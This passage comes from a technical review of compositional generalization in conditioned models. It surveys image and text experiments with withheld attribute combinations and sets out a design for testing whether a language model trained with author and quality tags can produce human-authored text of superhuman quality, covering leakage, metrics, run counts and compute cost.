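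For larger grids, Mahajan and colleagues describe which unseen cells are determined. Two seen cells are linked if they share a row or a column, and so differ in just one tag. If the links connect all the seen cells, and every tag value appears among them, the whole grid is determined. A square grid with d values per tag needs only 2d − 1 suitably placed cells out of d². By the same reasoning, a grid with two author types and five quality grades needs six cells out of ten. When the seen cells form unconnected groups, each group determines only the combinations of its own rows and columns, and combinations across groups remain undetermined.

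Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reach a similar result for image-recognition networks. They assume the network represents an image as a sum of vectors, for example one for its colour and one for its shape. If there are as many colours as shapes, and the vectors are as independent as possible, a classifier needs to see each colour and each shape in only two combinations to recognise all the other combinations.

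"Two per value" is not quite enough by itself, because the seen combinations must also be connected. The proof uses a connected ring, in which the first colour goes with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and so on until the last colour returns to the first shape. Four colours and four shapes could instead form two separate blocks of two colours and two shapes each. Every value would still have two partners, but nothing would connect the blocks. One combination in the ring is redundant because the others already imply its vector, so the minimum is again 2n − 1.

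In a grid with only two author types, withholding the human, superhuman pair means the superhuman tag appears with only one author type, so the two-per-value condition fails. The remaining three cells are still connected, so the same subtraction works for vectors if the representation is a sum. Adding a third author type, such as a human working with an AI, would pair the superhuman tag with a second author type and make it possible to check whether the sum holds.

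*Learning by Analogy* (2025) considers data generated by a hierarchy of hidden variables, each of which depends on a few others. According to the paper, a model can handle a new combination if, for every hidden variable, the required inputs have occurred together in some training example. For instance, a model can learn what "eating rice" looks like from a chicken and apply it to a peacock. By this criterion, spelling habits that depend only on the author could carry over to superhuman work, and so could the correctness of an argument if it depends only on quality. Anything that depends jointly on author and quality, such as the way a human would explain an idea that no human has yet had, could not carry over, because the required inputs occur together only in the withheld pair.

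Yi and colleagues give a more general condition. They use log-ratios to compare the distribution of hidden concepts under each setting of the attributes with the distribution under a reference setting. Two models that agree on the seen settings agree on an unseen one exactly when the equations linking the two models' log-ratios also hold for that setting. The additive rule guarantees this, and the framework also covers some cases in which attributes interact. In all these cases, the guarantee depends on an assumption about structure that the training loss on the seen settings cannot confirm.

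### Image models with combinations removed

Experiments with images show how far ordinary networks are from these ideal conditions. Gaudi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on celebrity faces labeled as male or female and smiling or not, but left out smiling men. As in the authorship example, this left three connected cells and one gap. When they asked for a smiling man, a standard model produced one 2.5 percent of the time, according to the classifiers. Their penalty for dependence between the attributes raised this to only 8.6 percent. In related samples meant to show smiling men, the standard methods drew long hair and earrings, so the request for a smile had also added features of the women who smiled in training.

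The penalty worked much better on simple three-dimensional scenes labelled with six attributes. Samples of unseen combinations drawn through the product formula were correct 52 percent of the time with a standard model and 91 percent with the penalty, compared with 95 percent when no combination was missing. The energy form probably fits coloured blocks better than faces, and it may well fit text worse than either.

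Uselis and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the variety of combinations separately. Their networks had to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and each value was paired with only one value of the other property, quadrupling the number of training images still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. The theory predicts this failure, since a grid in which every value has one partner is disconnected, and no amount of data on the seen combinations can determine the unseen ones.

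Their other results are more worrying, because connected grids failed too. With three values and two partners for each, digit recognition accuracy on unseen combinations fell by about 78 points. Accuracy rose as the researchers added values and combinations, but it passed 90 percent on most datasets only when training covered more than three quarters of the grid. By then, the networks' internal representations were also close to sums of vectors. Two partners per value are therefore enough for a network that already represents the properties additively, but far too few to make a new network learn to do so. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, which should have inflated the reported accuracy.

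Large pretrained image models had some of this structure. Given two combinations per value, the best of them recognised some properties in new combinations with more than 90 percent accuracy, but others much less accurately. A frontier language model may similarly combine some pairs of tags correctly and mishandle others, so its success on one pair is only weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

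These networks recognised images, whereas a tagged language model generates text. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested generation using scenes of simple objects. They varied two conditions with ten values each, such as the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube. The model received each condition as a separate token, much like two control tokens. The researchers withheld from none to 80% of the combinations and kept the total number of training images about the same.

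Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as more combinations were withheld from training. Accuracy on seen combinations mostly stayed high, except in counting. More training images helped but did not remove the decline. The model did best on pairs of colours, less well on colour and number, and worst on colour and position. Accuracy had fallen furthest when 80% of the combinations were withheld, although each value still appeared with two others in training, which is enough in the theory of Uselis and colleagues.

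The errors depended on the kind of attribute. With half of the grid missing, the model confused similar colours and drew one object too many or too few, but its mistakes about position had no clear pattern. In more realistic scenes, when the condition named two objects that had never appeared together, it often drew only one. A tagged language model could fail in any of these ways. Getting the quality grade slightly wrong would be much less serious than ignoring the human tag completely, so a test has to measure the two tags separately.

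Some evidence suggests that the structure of the learned model causes these successes and failures. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested image models on generating more objects than any training image contained. In the models that succeeded, each part of the image depended on only a few of the conditions. The models that failed lacked this property, and imposing it on one made it succeed. Nobody has an equally clear way to separate the parts of an essay that should depend on its author from those that should depend on its quality.

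The same problem appears in text classifiers. Mahajan and colleagues trained models to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. Negation words such as "not" are more common in contradictions. They dropped one combination of answer and negation at a time from the training data and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination in the test set. With ordinary training, this accuracy averaged 7.5 percent, compared with 68 percent when they dropped nothing. A classifier built around additive energies averaged 58.7 percent, compared with 74.7 percent when they dropped nothing. Its explicit assumption about structure recovered most of the loss, though choosing among three answers is much easier than writing a document.

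### Correlated tags

In a real corpus, authorship and quality are likely to be correlated even where no cell is empty. The extreme case is a corpus with only ordinary human text and superhuman AI text. In the invented example, the odds of the feature then rise from 1/9 to 4, a factor of 36, and the data don't determine how much of this factor is due to the author and how much to quality. If it is all due to the author, human text of superhuman quality has the feature at a rate of 0.1. If it is all due to quality, the rate is 0.8, and an equal division gives 0.4. All these answers satisfy the additive rule. Ordinary AI documents would show which is right, because they show what changes with the author while quality stays the same. A developer who discards routine chatbot text as worthless would lose that comparison.

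When the author and quality tags are correlated, a model also gains less in training from using both. The calculation from Castillo and colleagues implies this for the author tag on superhuman documents. Likewise, if every human document is ordinary, the quality tag adds nothing on human documents. The model could therefore learn to ignore either tag, and this argument does not predict which.

Other differences between the cells can look like an effect of quality. If the ordinary AI documents are mostly chatbot answers and the superhuman ones are mostly games by chess engines, then under the additive rule the whole difference between them counts as an effect of quality, including the chess notation. A request for a superhuman essay by a human would then raise the probability of chess moves. Dates cause the same problem if most of the superhuman documents are recent. An experimenter can avoid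 this by matching the cells for subject, length and date, but a developer who tags an existing corpus usually has to use the documents it contains.

Coarse tags may make such confusions worse. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image models combined attributes less well when they were trained with rounded or incomplete attribute values. A label such as "superhuman" is very coarse, since it covers both chess played slightly better than the world champion can play and a proof no human could follow.

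Rare pairs can cause difficulty without being absent. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They counted how often pairs of words shared a caption among 400 million captioned images and compared this with chance:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂))].

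Pointwise mutual information is zero for independent words, negative for words that appear together less often than chance would predict, and minus infinity for a withheld pair. Its formula divides by the frequency of each word, so it distinguishes unusual pairings from unusual words.

The researchers generated 200,000 images of paired concepts and asked CLIP to name one of the two. Accuracy rose with the pair's PMI (correlation 0.97). It was 14 points lower for the lowest 5 percent of pairs than for the highest. Larger models reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Training on photographs with unrelated objects pasted in nearly closed a similar gap on new photographs of that kind, but barely changed the result on the generated images. If tags behave the same way, a few hundred examples of excellent human work would not make the human tag reliable for work of that quality, and a remedy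 that works for chess might not work for mathematics.

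## How to build a pretraining test with withheld pairs

Suppose an experimenter collects answers to technical questions posted online between 2023 and 2026, some by people and some by AI systems. Every answer gets three tags: author (human or AI), quality (low, middle or high) and date (one of the four years). That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cells. The experimenter puts 500 million tokens in each, 12 billion in all, and matches the cells for subject and length. "High" means a correct and complete answer, which both people and AI systems can write, so real text exists for every cell.

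Under the additive rule, seven numbers give the log-odds of any text feature in all 24 cells: a baseline, one shift for the author, two for quality and three for the date. The table shows which cells to remove in three versions of the test.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human, low** | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove in hard |
| **Human, middle** | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove in hard |
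| **Human, high** | Remove in middle and hard | Remove in middle and hard | Remove in middle and hard | Remove in all three |
| **AI, low** | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| **AI, middle** | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| **AI, high** | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove in hard |

The easy version withholds only one cell, such as high-quality human answers from a single year. A model can pass it without combining "human" with "high", because it has read high-quality human answers from the other three years and may have learned them as a single type. If answers from 2025 and 2026 hardly differ, the test is trivial. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that a combination may look new but be equivalent to one in the training set, so many positive results may be artefacts of benchmark design.

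The middle version removes all high-quality human answers, which makes "human" and "high" a withheld pair. The hard version also removes human answers from 2026 and high-quality answers from 2026. A request for a high-quality human answer from 2026 then shares at most one tag value with any training document.

The three versions leave 23, 20 and 17 cells, enough to determine the seven numbers. The spare cells let the experimenter check parts of the additive rule, such as whether the author shift is the same every year. But in the middle and hard versions, no remaining cell shows whether human authorship and high quality interact, which is what the test is meant to find out.

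### Ways to choose the missing cells

In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) made their simplest split by removing one cell and training a model on the rest, then repeating this for every cell. This isolates one combination and barely changes the rest of the data. But the illustration would need 24 models, one per cell, and Zhong and colleagues call the workload too cumbersome.

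Few-shot coverage is the other extreme, keeping the fewest cells in which every value still appears. In the illustration, four cells are enough, one for each year, with the authors and quality levels spread among them. But four cells cannot determine seven numbers, so a model could fail just because the cells provide too little information. A fairer minimum is seven cells, for example low-quality AI answers from 2023 and six cells that each differ from it in one tag.

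Another approach is to show the model one value in only one context. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own but saw the other verbs in every combination. They were then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The equivalent for tags is to keep only low-quality human answers, which removes eight cells. This tests whether the model can apply the whole quality scale to an author it has seen at only one level.

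A failure on this split is hard to interpret because, as Lake and Baroni point out, the network may have had no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They returned 8, 16 or 32 of the longer "jump" commands to the training set to see how much direct evidence the network needed. An experimenter could return documents from a withheld cell in the same way. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) uses a version closer to a withheld pair, in which the modifiers "around" and "right" are both familiar but never occur together in training.

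A model may also fail because a tag value became rare when its cells were removed. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, guard against this by keeping single elements about equally common in training and testing while making their combinations as different as possible. They measure the difference between two frequency distributions p and q as

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α).

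D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For single elements, α is 0.5 and D must stay at or below 0.02. For combinations, α is 0.1, which gives more weight to whether a combination occurs in training at all than to how often it occurs. Zhong and colleagues adapted the method to tags by dividing the cells in half and searching for the division in which pairs of values differ most between the halves. The search needs at least three tags, because with two tags each pair is a single cell and there is nothing to optimise. Two of their methods lost accuracy with this division but almost none with random halves.

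Keeping single values equally common has a drawback, as the illustration shows. In the middle version, removing four equal cells lowers the share of human answers from 50 to 40 percent and that of high-quality answers from 33 to 20 percent. The experimenter can restore both shares by adding text to some of the remaining cells, but then two thirds of AI answers are high quality instead of one third. This stronger correlation between the tags makes their effects harder to separate. Equal cells seem the better default, with one extra run to check whether the changed shares matter.

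On a square grid, the experimenter can avoid this problem by removing diagonals. Jeong and colleagues removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals from their ten-by-ten grid. Each diagonal contains every row and column once, so all values lose the same number of partners. Uselis and colleagues also gave every value the same number of partners. These designs isolate the effect of coverage, but they do not suit an author tag with two values.

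The hard version of the illustration follows a method from Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. They choose a range of values for each attribute and remove every cell in which more than c attributes fall inside their ranges. The removed blocks are called orthotopes, which are boxes in any number of dimensions. With the ranges "human", "high" and "2026", setting c to 2 gives the easy version and setting it to 1 gives the hard one. The hard version tests all three pairs in one training run instead of three, but it removes more data at once, so a low score may partly reflect less varied training.

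Setting c to 0 removes every document that is human, high quality or from 2026. The model never reads those tags, so the experiment tests whether it can extrapolate to new values instead of whether it can combine familiar ones. None of the image models that Camposampiero and colleagues trained handled unseen values properly. Similarly, in *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), text models trained without any news from one continent were worse at predicting that continent's news, and location tags did not make up for the missing text.

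Some grids can only be filled in a simulation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) therefore specifies which sets of cells someone could collect before addressing what a model should learn from them. The illustration starts in 2023 because there are few AI essays from 1990.

### Comparison runs

A model's output for a withheld pair is hard to interpret without a full-coverage run, which trains a comparison model on every pair. The comparison model shows what the same network does when it has direct evidence for the withheld pair. If it also fails, the missing pair does not explain the failure. This can easily happen when a model is given two tags. *Beyond URLs* reported that a model given both a web address and a fine-grained quality score did not seem to use either consistently.

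Another run trains a model on the same documents without tags. If that model writes equally good human-style answers from the prompt alone, the tags contributed nothing. Fan and colleagues added a run with the opening and closing markers but nothing between them, which separates the effect of the markers from that of their contents. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave tags at inference to models that had never trained with them. These models can respond to a readable tag like "author: human" because they know the words, so this test measures how much of the effect comes from the words' ordinary meaning.

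A shuffled-tag run keeps tags that look informative but breaks their link to the text. The random strings that Gao and colleagues used, by contrast, still grouped documents by source. In the illustration, the experimenter should shuffle author tags only among documents of the same quality and year, which leaves the same cells empty. This also preserves an indirect signal in the middle version, where no human document is high quality and the human tag therefore predicts lower quality. If the human tag changes the shuffled model's output, that signal is a likely cause. Only a larger or different change in the main run would show that the model had learned something about human writing.

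Removing four cells also removes 2 billion tokens. The experimenter can replace them with new documents from the other 20 cells, raising each from 500 to 600 million tokens, as Jeong and colleagues did with images. This keeps the total the same, but the model reads more text from each remaining cell. Adding 2 billion tokens of unrelated, untagged text instead keeps both the total and the size of the other cells the same. Both choices change the training mixture, which can affect the result. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) held the training budget fixed and found that a source could help as a small share of the mixture and hurt as a large one. Running both versions is safer because it shows whether the result depends on the choice.

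### Leakage

Text from a withheld pair can still enter training under other tags or none, most simply as an untagged copy. If a tagged model's training data includes high-quality human answers as plain text, the model has trained on what the experimenter meant to withhold. That may be acceptable if the experiment tests whether a model can attach familiar text to a new pair of tags, but not if the withheld pair stands in for human work of superhuman quality, because the corpus would contain no such text in any form.

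Paraphrases are harder to find than copies. An AI answer may restate the best human answer to the same question, and a later human answer may quote it, so deleting only the tagged original would leave most of its content in the training data. The experimenter could set aside a group of questions for testing and remove every answer to them, whoever wrote it, along with any pages that discuss those answers.

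Tagging errors also leave examples of the withheld pair in the training data. If the quality scorer grades 5 percent of high-quality human answers as middling, 25 million tokens from each year stay in training under the wrong tag. A person should check a sample of the documents near the boundary between the two grades.

When Lake and Baroni included "turn left" in training only as a command on its own, their best network still handled about 90 percent of the longer commands that contained it, compared with about 1 percent when they did the same with "jump". Other training commands, such as "walk left", also required turning left, but none required jumping as part of a longer sequence. Similarly, a model could learn a rare human habit from AI answers that imitate it, even after the experimenter had removed the matching tag pair.

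Style cues in a test prompt, such as a stock opening phrase from an AI answer or a forum poster's mention of their job, can also let the model infer the author without using the tag. Prompts should therefore be the same for both authors and end before either has written anything.

The quality score may depend on authorship. Fan and colleagues took their scores from a classifier trained on 450,000 pages that a language model had graded for educational value. If such a classifier gives higher scores to AI-like prose, the human answers with top scores will mostly be those that resemble AI answers. The withheld text will then look like AI text, and a model that ignores the human tag will seem to pass the test. For technical questions, the experimenter could instead check whether the answer is correct or the code runs. Grading each author group on its own curve would create the opposite problem,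 because "high" would mean a different level of quality for humans than for AI systems.

### Measuring the answer

The most direct measure is how often the output matches each tag. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, asked for a topic or sentiment together with a length, and reported the accuracy for each attribute and for both at once. The separate figures matter because an average can hide the fact that a model ignores one tag. A model that always follows the quality tag and never the author tag averages 50 percent but never satisfies both. A model that follows each tag independently in a random half of its answers also averages 50 percent, but it satisfies both about 25 percent of the time.

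These figures depend on the classifiers that judge the output. An author classifier trained without excellent human answers may label every excellent answer as AI. The experimenter should therefore train it on all 24 cells, including the withheld one, and test it on genuine text from that cell before using it. The experimenter must also keep the classifier's training data and judgements out of the language model's training data.

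Another measure avoids classifiers altogether. Let x be a genuine document from the withheld cell, H the human tag and S the top quality tag. The experimenter computes

average of [log p_full(x | H, S) − log p_withheld(x | H, S)],

where the subscripts refer to the full-coverage model and the model trained without the pair. The result is the extra loss caused by never having seen the pair, apart from random differences between runs. Most tokens would be the same whoever wrote the answer, so this number may be small even when the model handles the author badly. It helps to compute log p(x | H, S) − log p(x | A, S) as well, with A for the AI tag. If this difference is close to zero on human documents, the author tag has little effect at high quality.

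Paired switching checks whether changing the tag changes the output in the right direction. Mukherjee and colleagues asked the same question about two countries with different correct answers. Their strict measure counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the right answer for both countries. A softer measure uses only the scores of those two answers and requires the correct one to score higher for each country. For authorship, the pair could be a human and an AI answer to the same question, both of high quality. The human answer should score higher under the human tag, and the AI answer under the AI tag. A model that always scores AI prose higher fails the pair because it is right only under the AI tag.

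The model's own prediction of a missing tag gives a view of what it has inferred. If the training loss included the tags, the experimenter can give the model the "high" tag and read off the probability that the author tag will be "human". A value near zero shows that the model has learned that the combination does not occur. It is the correct prediction for this corpus, so it does not count as a failure. To find out whether the model can recognise a human author in the text when that gap is set aside, the experimenter can assume that both authors are equally likely beforehand and compute

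P(H | x, S) = p(x | H, S) / [p(x | H, S) + p(x | A, S)].

The model's probability of human authorship should be well above one half for genuine human documents from the withheld cell. The same calculation can be applied to the model's own output. If the model writes an answer under the human tag and then classifies it as AI-written, the answer doesn't match what the model has learned to classify as human writing.

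Finally, the interaction contrast measures how far a set of four cells departs from the additive rule. With O for ordinary quality and logit(r) = log[r / (1 − r)] for a feature that occurs at rate r,

I = logit(HS) − logit(AS) − logit(HO) + logit(AO).

In the earlier example, explicit lists of assumptions appeared at rates of 0.1 in ordinary human text, 0.4 in ordinary AI text and 0.8 in superhuman AI text. The contrast then depends only on the rate in the remaining cell. Suppose that rate is 0.6 in genuine text.

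| Behaviour on the withheld pair | Rate of the feature | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys only the author tag | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| Follows the additive rule | 0.4 | 0 |
| Matches genuine text | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| Obeys only the quality tag | 0.8 | 1.79 |

For the second row, the contrast is −0.41 − 1.39 + 2.20 − 0.41, or zero apart from rounding. A contrast of zero shows that the model combined the tags additively, but the correct value here is 0.81. The experimenter should therefore compare the contrast with those in genuine text and in the full-coverage run. In the 24-cell design, low and high quality replace O and S, and the experimenter computes a separate contrast for each year. The feature should be neither very rare nor nearly universal, because the logit is unstable for rates near 0 and 1.

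### When no genuine text exists

For human work of superhuman quality, an experimenter can measure paired switching with invented alternatives and ask the model to predict its own tags. But no genuine documents of this kind exist, so there is nothing to score, no full-coverage run and no correct value for the interaction contrast. Testing against a right answer requires a stand-in combination that does have genuine documents.

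| Stand-in | Text to withhold | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker author class | The best answers by novices or small models | The class can already produce such work |
| Chess | Human games above a chosen strength | Moves say little about how people explain ideas |
| Human accounts of AI discoveries | Explanations by people of results that AI systems found | Only the prose is human |
| Artificial authors | Text from programs with known rules | The experimenter decides what the right combination is |

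The weaker author class is probably the most useful for text. The author tags could be "small model" and "large model", with the small model's best answers withheld. If the small model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the experimenter can generate thousands of attempts and keep the correct ones, which are real examples of high-quality answers from a weak author. The design otherwise works as before. The experimenter needs to match the questions for difficulty, because otherwise the small model's successes will mostly be on easier questions.

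Another weakness of this stand-in is that a small model's lucky answer may differ from its usual work only in being correct, whereas human work far beyond present ability might need new concepts and new ways of explaining them. Chess comes closer in one respect, since engines play better than any person, but the withheld human games still have to be games that people have played. With artificial authors, an experimenter can set any rule, including one in which excellence changes an author's style completely. Trying several rules can show which ones a network tends to apply to withheld pairs, but not which one describes people.

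### How many models to train

In a test of whether this kind of training leads to a behaviour, the sample size is the number of training runs. A million answers from one trained model can show precisely how that model behaves, but they all depend on the same random starting parameters and the same order of training documents. For a claim about withheld pairs in general, the number of different withheld pairs also matters.

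If an experimenter tests K pairs, trains R models for each and draws n answers from every model, the variance of the average compliance rate is roughly

σ²_pair / K + σ²_run / (KR) + σ²_answer / (KRn).

Collecting more answers reduces only the last term. Suppose compliance for one pair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Collecting 10,000 answers from a single model gives an estimate of average compliance with a standard error of about 20 points, while collecting 1,000 from each of ten models reduces the error to about 6 points. The result still applies to only one pair, since K is 1.

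Variation of this size is realistic. *Complexity Induction* (2026) trained image classifiers on ten combinations of colour and shape, using a method that blends training labels, and repeated the training 80 times. Accuracy on withheld combinations ranged from below 10 percent to above 90 percent, depending on the random start. Accuracy also depended on which combinations were withheld. The method worked for red circles and yellow triangles, but in another test it failed on one of the two withheld combinations.

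Ordinary validation scores don't show how a model will handle withheld combinations. In *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021), nearly all the models scored above 99 percent on familiar kinds of sentences, but between 10 and 70 percent on new combinations. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which copies of one architecture learned opposite rules from the same data, each consistent with the training set. In a tag experiment, one run might ignore the author and another might ignore the quality, so averaging their results would suggest a compromise that neither model learned.

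The experimenter should plot every run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results on an arithmetic task fell into two groups, successes and failures, and reported the share of successful runs along with their average score. A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of that share. If three runs out of three succeed, the true success rate could be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74 percent. Using a separate withheld pair to choose settings and checkpoints would keep those choices from biasing the final test.

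Pretraining runs can differ even when their average scores agree. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly similar across runs, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers after sudden jumps in training loss. Computing costs kept the project from testing larger models.

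Mukherjee and colleagues report figures that can be used to estimate how much compute a tag experiment needs. They trained each model on 41.9 billion tokens with four A100 GPUs, which took about three days for a model with 500 million parameters and five days for one with a billion. They trained each model only once, and they note that measuring the randomness of pretraining requires repeated runs.

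The illustration needs less text per run but many more runs. It withholds each of the six author and quality pairs in turn and adds four comparison conditions. Training ten runs of each condition makes 100 models. The table scales the measured times down to 12 billion tokens and assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figures for 100 million and 3 billion parameters are rough extrapolations.

| Parameters | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 100 runs | Cost |
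|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| 500 million | 80 | 8,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 billion | 140 | 14,000 | $28,000 |
| 3 billion | 410 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The cost in the last row is too low, because 12 billion tokens is very little text for a model with 3 billion parameters. At the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, each run would need 60 billion tokens, and the full set would cost about $410,000. A sensible budget would use models with 100 million to 500 million parameters for most of the repetitions and include a few larger runs to see whether the pattern changes with size.

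## Text models tested on attributes they had not seen together

Most direct tests on text take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of labelled documents. The labels describe attributes such as topic, sentiment or length, and the experimenter leaves out some combinations. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used GPT-2 and models of similar size, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they still give the clearest side-by-side scores for seen and unseen combinations.

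### A missing length label

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on news stories with four topics and three length ranges, and on Yelp reviews with five levels of sentiment and five length ranges. Each request was an English sentence, such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." For one topic at a time, they left length out of the requests, so the training data might include requests for short business stories and for sports stories with length unspecified, but never for short sports stories. At test time they asked for both attributes and counted an output as correct only if it matched both.

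They compared two ways of using the request. A prefix model reads it before the text, much as a tagged model reads its tags. The other method, FUDGE, combines a language model that never reads the request with a classifier that judges whether the text so far fits it:

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, request) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p(fits the request | x₁, …, xᵢ).

| Method and data | Nothing left out | Unseen combinations |
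|---|---|---|
| Prefix model, news | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| FUDGE, news | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Prefix model, reviews | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| FUDGE, reviews | 64.0% | 4.6% |

With five sentiments and five lengths, a model that ignored the request would be right about 4 percent of the time, so FUDGE lost practically all control over the reviews. Its writing also deteriorated. The likely cause is the classifier, whose training included no requests that combined the chosen topic or sentiment with a length. Its errors on such requests would distort every token.

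The prefix model's small loss is encouraging, but the test was easy. Sports stories of every length stayed in the training data, and only the length label was missing from their requests. "Short" also means the same thing for every topic, so the model could learn it from business news.

### Withheld combinations in dialogue

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, removed the text as well as the label. They used everyday conversations in which each reply has one of six emotions and one of four acts, such as informing or asking a question. They started with DialoGPT, a conversational language model, trained it on 18 of the 24 combinations and tested it on the other six.

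The comparison included CTRL, which here means fine-tuning with control codes in the style of Keskar and colleagues. Its accuracy on emotion fell from 71.27 percent on seen combinations to 67.34 on unseen ones, and its accuracy on acts fell from 43.15 to 33.50. The original DialoGPT scored 27.82 on acts for the same unseen combinations, so the codes added less than six points. The seen and unseen scores come from different combinations, so part of the fall may be because the unseen ones were harder.

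Zeng and colleagues' own method, DCG, lost only 0.41 points on emotion and 0.11 on acts. It passes the attribute words through a shared layer that turns them into a prompt, and adds a training loss. Leaving the preceding dialogue out of the notation, the loss for a real reply r with the combination c is

−log [p(r | c) / (p(r | c) + Σ p(r | c′))],

where the sum runs over altered combinations c′. The loss is small when the reply is much more likely under its true combination than under the altered ones. Without it, emotion accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 70.66 to 60.41 percent.

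But the altered combinations include some that Zeng and colleagues had withheld. Those pairs of labels therefore appeared in DCG's training, although only next to replies that did not match them. A strict test would keep withheld pairs out of training entirely.

The researchers also found a clear case of tag neglect in CatPrompt, another method, which learns a separate prompt for each attribute and joins the prompts at test time. When they plotted the joined prompts, the 24 combinations nearly collapsed into four points, one for each act. Emotion hardly affected the joined prompt, so the model had little chance of producing the requested emotion. The researchers attributed this to the order of the prompts, since the act came last.

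### Larger gaps on harder splits

DCG's near-perfect result did not hold in broader tests. Zhong and colleagues tried it and other methods on four sets of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. They used the three kinds of split described earlier, which withhold one combination, withhold half of them, or keep as few as possible. The table gives accuracy averaged over the attributes, first for seen combinations and then for unseen ones.

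| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Fewest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| CatPrompt | 64.0 → 60.3 | 60.5 → 48.3 | 62.5 → 46.2 |
| Distributional Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
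| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |

CTRL, contrastive prefixes and DCG learn from all the attributes of a document together. They lost three to four points when one combination was missing from training, and 12 to 22 when training covered the fewest combinations. Distributional Lens learns each attribute separately and then searches for text that satisfies them all. It scored highest on seen combinations in every column, so a developer who tested only those would have chosen it, but it lost 29 points when one combination was missing.

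PPLM, which steers an already trained model with a classifier, has the smallest gap between scores on seen and unseen combinations because it hardly controls the text's attributes at all. On the dataset with 40 combinations, random text would score about 42.5 percent, and PPLM scored 42.49 with one combination withheld. A small gap is evidence that a model generalizes only if its score on seen combinations is well above chance.

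The decline from left to right also fits a result for image generators in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), where the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the amount of data.

Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the gap with meta-learning, which here means practising on small artificial versions of the test. The program draws one batch of documents, B₁, and a second, B₂, whose combinations rearrange the attributes in B₁. It takes a trial training step on B₁ and measures how well the adjusted model predicts B₂. The total loss is

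L(θ; B₁) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; B₁); B₂),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the size of the trial step and λ for the weight of the practice test. The model thus learns to make updates that also help with rearranged combinations.

The method improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but by 3.64 points at most. That gain came with CTRL on one set of restaurant reviews, where accuracy rose from 74.63 to 78.27 percent. Accuracy on seen combinations there was about 86 percent, so most of the gap remained. The method cannot run on the split with the fewest combinations in training, because none of the seen combinations can be formed by rearranging the attributes of others. CTRL, DCG and contrastive prefixes lost the most accuracy on that split. The method also cannot run on a two-by-two grid with one withheld pair, because rearranging the attributes of human,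 ordinary text and AI, superhuman text produces the withheld pair.

### When the request itself is at fault

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) used the same benchmark with newer models and found that a trained model can fail or succeed depending on how a program converts the request into the model's input. In their design, an encoder compresses a review into a short numerical code with a separate part for each attribute, and a generator learns to rebuild the review from the code. A user who wants a new review has no text to encode, so a program must derive the code from the requested attributes.

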